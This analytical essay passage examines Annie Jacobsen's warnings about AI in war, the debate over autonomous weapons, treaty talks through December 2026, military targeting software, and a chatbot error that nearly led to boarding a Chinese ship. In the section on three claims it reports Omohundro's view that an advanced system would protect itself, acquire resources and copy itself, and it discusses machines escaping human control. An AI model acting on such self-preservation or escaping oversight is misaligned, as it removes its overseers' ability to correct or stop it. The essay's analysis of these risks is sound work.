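Jacobsen said little about AI in 2024, although her best-known warning about technology had ended with an unstoppable intelligent machine. Michael Mechanic's *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of 'Nuclear War'* (2024), which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished that April, doesn't mention AI, and she didn't raise it in her long conversation with 80,000 Hours. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, also interviewed her that month. The chapter list for its *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War* (2024) includes time pressure,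 cyberattacks and the concentration of power, but nothing on AI.

Lex Fridman came closest to getting her to discuss AI in war. Near the end of their interview he observed that people were delegating decisions about war, "including nuclear war", to AI. But he immediately asked whether she hoped humans would settle other planets, and she replied that she was all for adventure. A few minutes later she mentioned AI herself, as one of several new technologies that make the human desire to fight more dangerous, perhaps faster than the average person can keep up with. A year later Cowen suggested that AI might become a weapon of mutual deterrence, like biological or chemical arms, and she responded only about biological weapons.

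In episode 2174 of Joe Rogan's podcast, also in 2024, Jacobsen predicted that the defence industry would secretly lead the direction of AI. A machine-made transcript doesn't name the speakers, so the attribution to her relies on context. The prediction applies her view of DARPA to a new technology. It doesn't fit the AI of 2024 well, because commercial companies had built the leading systems and were selling them to the public, though military uses could still have been secret.

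She also repeated a comparison that Garrett Kenyon, the Los Alamos scientist she had visited in 2014, made between how a phone and a person recognise a face. Rogan objected that machines could already recognise people at a distance. He was right, and her own story about the police chief in El Segundo supports him. She was still using Kenyon's ten-year-old point about the limits of machines after her reporting had shown it was out of date.

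Finally, she said that nuclear war could come before anyone learns what AI does. Her comment was about which danger is nearer, and doesn't mean she had stopped worrying about AI.

None of this amounts to a position on AI in nuclear command. Readers could infer from the six-minute window either that a president short of time needs a machine's help or that machines would shorten the time further. When she told Conversations with Tyler that "no human should have that power", she meant that countries should disarm so that nobody ever has to make the launch decision, though her words could also sound like an argument for handing it to a computer.

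### Secrecy and the informed public

Throughout these years Jacobsen blamed secrecy and believed public knowledge could correct it. In 2015 she quoted Eisenhower on the need for an alert citizenry. In 2024 she told 80,000 Hours that for decades small groups of military men had made plans that could kill millions or billions of people. The American war plan of 1960 would have killed 600 million people, including half the population of China, which was not a party to the war. She pointed out to Mechanic that several presidents had promised to end launch on warning but stopped talking about it once in office. She called this a dangerous kind of secret-keeping and said that change is possible only if people know about the problem.

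Her examples suggest that secrecy is only part of the problem. John Rubel, who had taken part in the discussions of the 1960 plan, described it in a short memoir in 2008, and by her account almost nobody read it. She told Brosnahan that the Pentagon's robot plans were never classified, though people had to hunt for them. In both cases the information was available, but the public wasn't paying attention. A vivid book can help draw that attention, which is a fair defence of the terrifying style of *Nuclear War*.

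Her favourite evidence that this works is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983. Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In the version she gave Mechanic, he then phoned Mikhail Gorbachev, and their talks led to deep cuts in the world's nuclear arsenals. That sequence is wrong, because Gorbachev did not become Soviet leader until March 1985. Cowen pointed out to her that Reagan had begun with a large arms build-up, and she agreed that he had needed to negotiate from strength. The film may well have moved Reagan, but he had the power to act on it and other viewers did not, so the story is better evidence that frightening a president works than that informing the public does.

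### Biological weapons in 2026

In July 2026 Jacobsen published *Biological War*, a scenario about a genetically modified plague. According to Hamish de Bretton-Gordon's review *Apocalypse Now* (2026), a real explosion at Russia's Vector laboratory in 2019 inspired it. AI was now a regular topic of her interviews, though in a new role. The programme notes for Future of Life Institute's *First 24 Hours of a Bioweapon Attack* list the possibility that AI will make pathogens easier to engineer, and GZERO Media's *Bioweapons, AI, and the end of the world, with Annie Jacobsen* (2026) is described similarly. The Jordan Harbinger Show summarised her as reporting that, according to experts, someone with basic biology and help from AI could make a bioweapon in a basement. In these accounts AI teaches people things that only a few specialists used to know, rather than choosing targets or escaping its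 makers. This complicates her usual remedy of informing the public. She still believes that knowledge is one of the best defences, according to the introduction to PBS's *Annie Jacobsen and Geoff Bennett discuss Biological War on Settle In*, and the public does need to know how an outbreak would unfold and which laboratories are taking risks. But some of the secrets about pathogens are instructions for making them, and publishing those would increase the danger.

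## How does her warning compare with the debate on human control and with what armies now do?

When Jacobsen published her warning in 2015, governments had only just begun to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Her Time article drew on several participants in the wider debate. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, told diplomats in Geneva that no weapon should select and attack human targets by itself. Human Rights Watch argued that such weapons would undermine human dignity. Steve Omohundro thought an arms race had begun, and Stephen Hawking asked whether people could control AI at all in the long run.

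She got some of the history wrong. She dates the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons to 2013, but governments only agreed that November to hold one, and it took place over four days in May 2014. It was an informal meeting of experts under an existing treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and had no power to outlaw anything. She also says that Human Rights Watch released *Losing Humanity* to coincide with the meeting, but that report came out in November 2012. The report timed for the meeting was *Shaking the Foundations*, which fits her quotation about the right to life and human dignity. These mistakes don't change what the campaigners were arguing.

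### Three different claims

A bigger problem is that Jacobsen runs three claims together:

- a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it works (the moral claim);
- the machine will make mistakes, break down or fall to hackers (the technical claim);
- machines may become intelligent enough to escape human control altogether (the superintelligence claim).

Sharkey makes both the moral and the technical claim. He told Jacobsen that "there is a line that must not be crossed", and he listed likely failures, including coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks. He would still object if engineers fixed all of these. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who debated Sharkey at the 2014 meeting, disputed the technical claim. He thought robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger, though he supported a moratorium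 in the meantime.

Human Rights Watch, the UN and the Red Cross also make the moral claim. A joint appeal by the UN and the Red Cross in August 2026 came with a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments have banned anti-personnel mines, which don't weigh a victim's life either, so a sceptic who cites them as a precedent has a weak argument.

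Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, gives a better example in his book *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 a girl of about five or six walked around his team's position in the Afghan mountains, apparently scouting for Taliban fighters. Scharre believes the law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody considered it. A robot that followed the law perfectly might have fired, so obeying the law isn't enough to answer the moral claim.

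Hawking made the superintelligence claim, and so did Omohundro, although Jacobsen quotes him only on the arms race. Omohundro's main worry was that a sufficiently rational system would protect itself, acquire resources and copy itself unless its designers took great care.

The technical claim that machines are too stupid to trust is also in tension with the superintelligence claim that they will become too clever to stop. Both could come true at different times, but each needs its own evidence. Kenyon's remark that computers were "blind" supported only the technical claim.

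Omohundro's prediction of an arms race has held up well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August 2026 more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the United States to slow AI development. Others, including some in the Trump administration, answered, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they estimated at roughly six months. But that race is about AI in general, and a country could stay in it without letting weapons choose whom to kill.

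### Public knowledge, bans and rules

Jacobsen's remedy is to inform the public. "For the public to stay informed, the public has to be informed," she wrote in Time. This would help with any of the three claims, but it leaves open what informed citizens should demand.

Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. The Red Cross has called for similar rules since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users can't predict, and would limit where, for how long and against what an army could use the rest. Such rules could allow the Phalanx, because it shoots at missiles, but would not allow Jacobsen's hunter-killer.

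Michael Horowitz and Scharre think some autonomy is lawful and manageable. Their 2015 paper on meaningful human control started from weapons that armies already use. They argued that the law of war binds people, so the commander who releases a weapon must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge that the attack is lawful. Engineers must test the weapon, and the military must train its operators, so that it behaves as the commander expects. A standard that demanded control at every moment of flight would rule out homing missiles that armies have used for decades, some of which cause less accidental damage than unguided bombs.

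This works well for a missile fired at a known radar at sea, but less well in a city or against an enemy trying to fool the software, because tests can't cover every trick. Scharre has made this point himself, warning in 2016 that a flaw in an autonomous weapon could repeat across a whole fleet before anyone intervenes, whereas a tired soldier makes one mistake. He and Sharkey therefore agree on much of the technical claim but differ over whether armies can keep the risk acceptably low.

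### The treaty talks

The CCW, the convention whose members banned blinding lasers in 1995, works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", wording that left open whether the result would be a treaty. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

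On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, so the Congressional Research Service's older statement that governments had never agreed on a definition is out of date. But the text was only a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

The next step was the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

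Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but it was not adopted. By Thursday evening, the main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

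Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia in his headline. By his account, both countries weakened the text earlier, but Russia was the one that refused the final wording on the last night. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the diluted agreement to opposition from both. As of December 2026, states have agreed to keep working on an instrument but not on whether it will be legally binding.

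No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and the majorities there are much larger. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for further talks. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* covers a vote with a similar number of states in favour. But these resolutions don't oblige any country to give up a weapon.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would put pressure on both countries without binding them.

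This is a problem for Jacobsen's remedy, because most governments already want rules and the public can already learn which countries are resisting them. More public knowledge might still change American policy, since American voters can punish their government for its position, but it is hard to see how it would change Russia's.

### Targeting software and drones

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software find objects in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. After thousands of its employees protested in 2018, Google let its contract for the project expire. Other companies continued the work, and Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the dashboard that Horowitz uses as his example of decision support. Within a few years of Jacobsen's visit to Kenyon, the Pentagon was using software to recognise things in war zones, but people still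 decided whether to attack the possible targets it found.

That arrangement depends on the people being good at their jobs. In 2026 The Decoder reported that the US military had used AI to pick thousands of targets but had missed a note that one of them was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had nearly died out as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the military adopted the software when it was running short of people able to catch its mistakes.

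The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI is also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

The war in Ukraine is closer to what Jacobsen feared. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio signals, which can cut a pilot off from a drone just before it hits. Engineers on both sides have responded with software that lets the pilot lock onto a target and then steers the drone the rest of the way, even if it loses the signal. Under the Pentagon's definition this is still semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. But a drone that can follow a vehicle without its pilot already has much of what it would need to search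 for one, and jamming gives both armies a strong reason to build drones that do.

It is harder to establish how often anyone has taken it. Deen lists Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars as places where autonomous weapons are spreading, but also calls the weapons "unmanned", which can also describe drones flown by a pilot on the ground. Jacobsen's writing has the same ambiguity. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode.

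### Companies and DARPA

Jacobsen expected DARPA to lead the development of military AI, and it did contribute. In 2018 the agency announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years, whose stated aim was to turn computers from tools into partners that can adapt to new situations. In 2023, in another DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution, software flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

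DARPA said that programme was about trust, which makes it a much better example for Jacobsen than the oxytocin research was. The agency publicly announced that it wanted pilots to hand close combat over to software, and that its researchers took physiological measurements of pilots in the cockpit to gauge how far they trusted the software.

But in the 2020s the Pentagon began adopting general-purpose language models that companies had built for civilian customers. Jacobsen had suspected that medical research would also be used for weapons, with DARPA deciding what to do with the results. The military was only one of many customers for language models, and a supplier could try to set conditions.

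In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged that declaration in court.

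Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he allowed that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He could therefore drop his objection as models improve, whereas Sharkey's would still apply. The dispute also showed that a supplier's limits guarantee little, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. Jacobsen was right to ask who decides how the military uses a technology, but she looked for the answer mainly inside DARPA.

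### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the American military, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The military prepared to intercept the ship and sent up aircraft, and two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel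 were getting ready to board. Officials then looked at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

The chatbot answered the analyst's question, and the analyst used AI to write up the answer as a report. People then circulated the report and prepared to act on it, but officials stopped the operation when they checked. The chatbot never escaped human control, so the incident doesn't support the superintelligence claim, though it does support the technical one. The chatbot was also not a weapon, so the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, which governs weapons, would not have covered it.

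Automation bias explains the analyst's part fairly well, if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the intercepts. It explains the response of the officers who received the report less well, because they may not have known that a chatbot was involved. They trusted the report because it came in a familiar format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Warning them about overreliance on computers would have done little good. They needed a label saying how the analyst had reached the finding, and a way to trace it back to the intercepts. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

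Even news reports can be inconsistent about whether to blame a person or an AI system for an error. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that the analyst misidentified the cargo, but the article says that the chatbot did.

The story needs some caution because it relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. This kind of mistake can also happen without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. With AI, one analyst can produce a polished report faster and without colleagues who might have raised doubts.

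The incident resembles Jacobsen's later warning more than her first one. As with the training tape in 1979, bad information reached people who were ready to act, and somebody checked in time. The incident also resembles the Aegis story that a man told her at Google, in which instructors taught crews to trust the computer. It partly supports what she says about secrecy, because the public learned of it months later and only through leaks.

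### AI in nuclear command

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar principle into American defence law the following month. As of December 2026 the agreement with China is still a political statement, not a treaty. It covers only the decision, while AI could also shape what a president believes when making it. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, including through conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside nuclear command. The Chinese ship is a small example of how that could happen. In that case officials had time to go back to the original intelligence after the aircraft had taken off, but a president in Jacobsen's scenario has about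 six minutes. Her argument about that six-minute window is stronger here than anything she wrote about robots, because a president could keep full control of the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, and still order a launch because of a machine's mistake.
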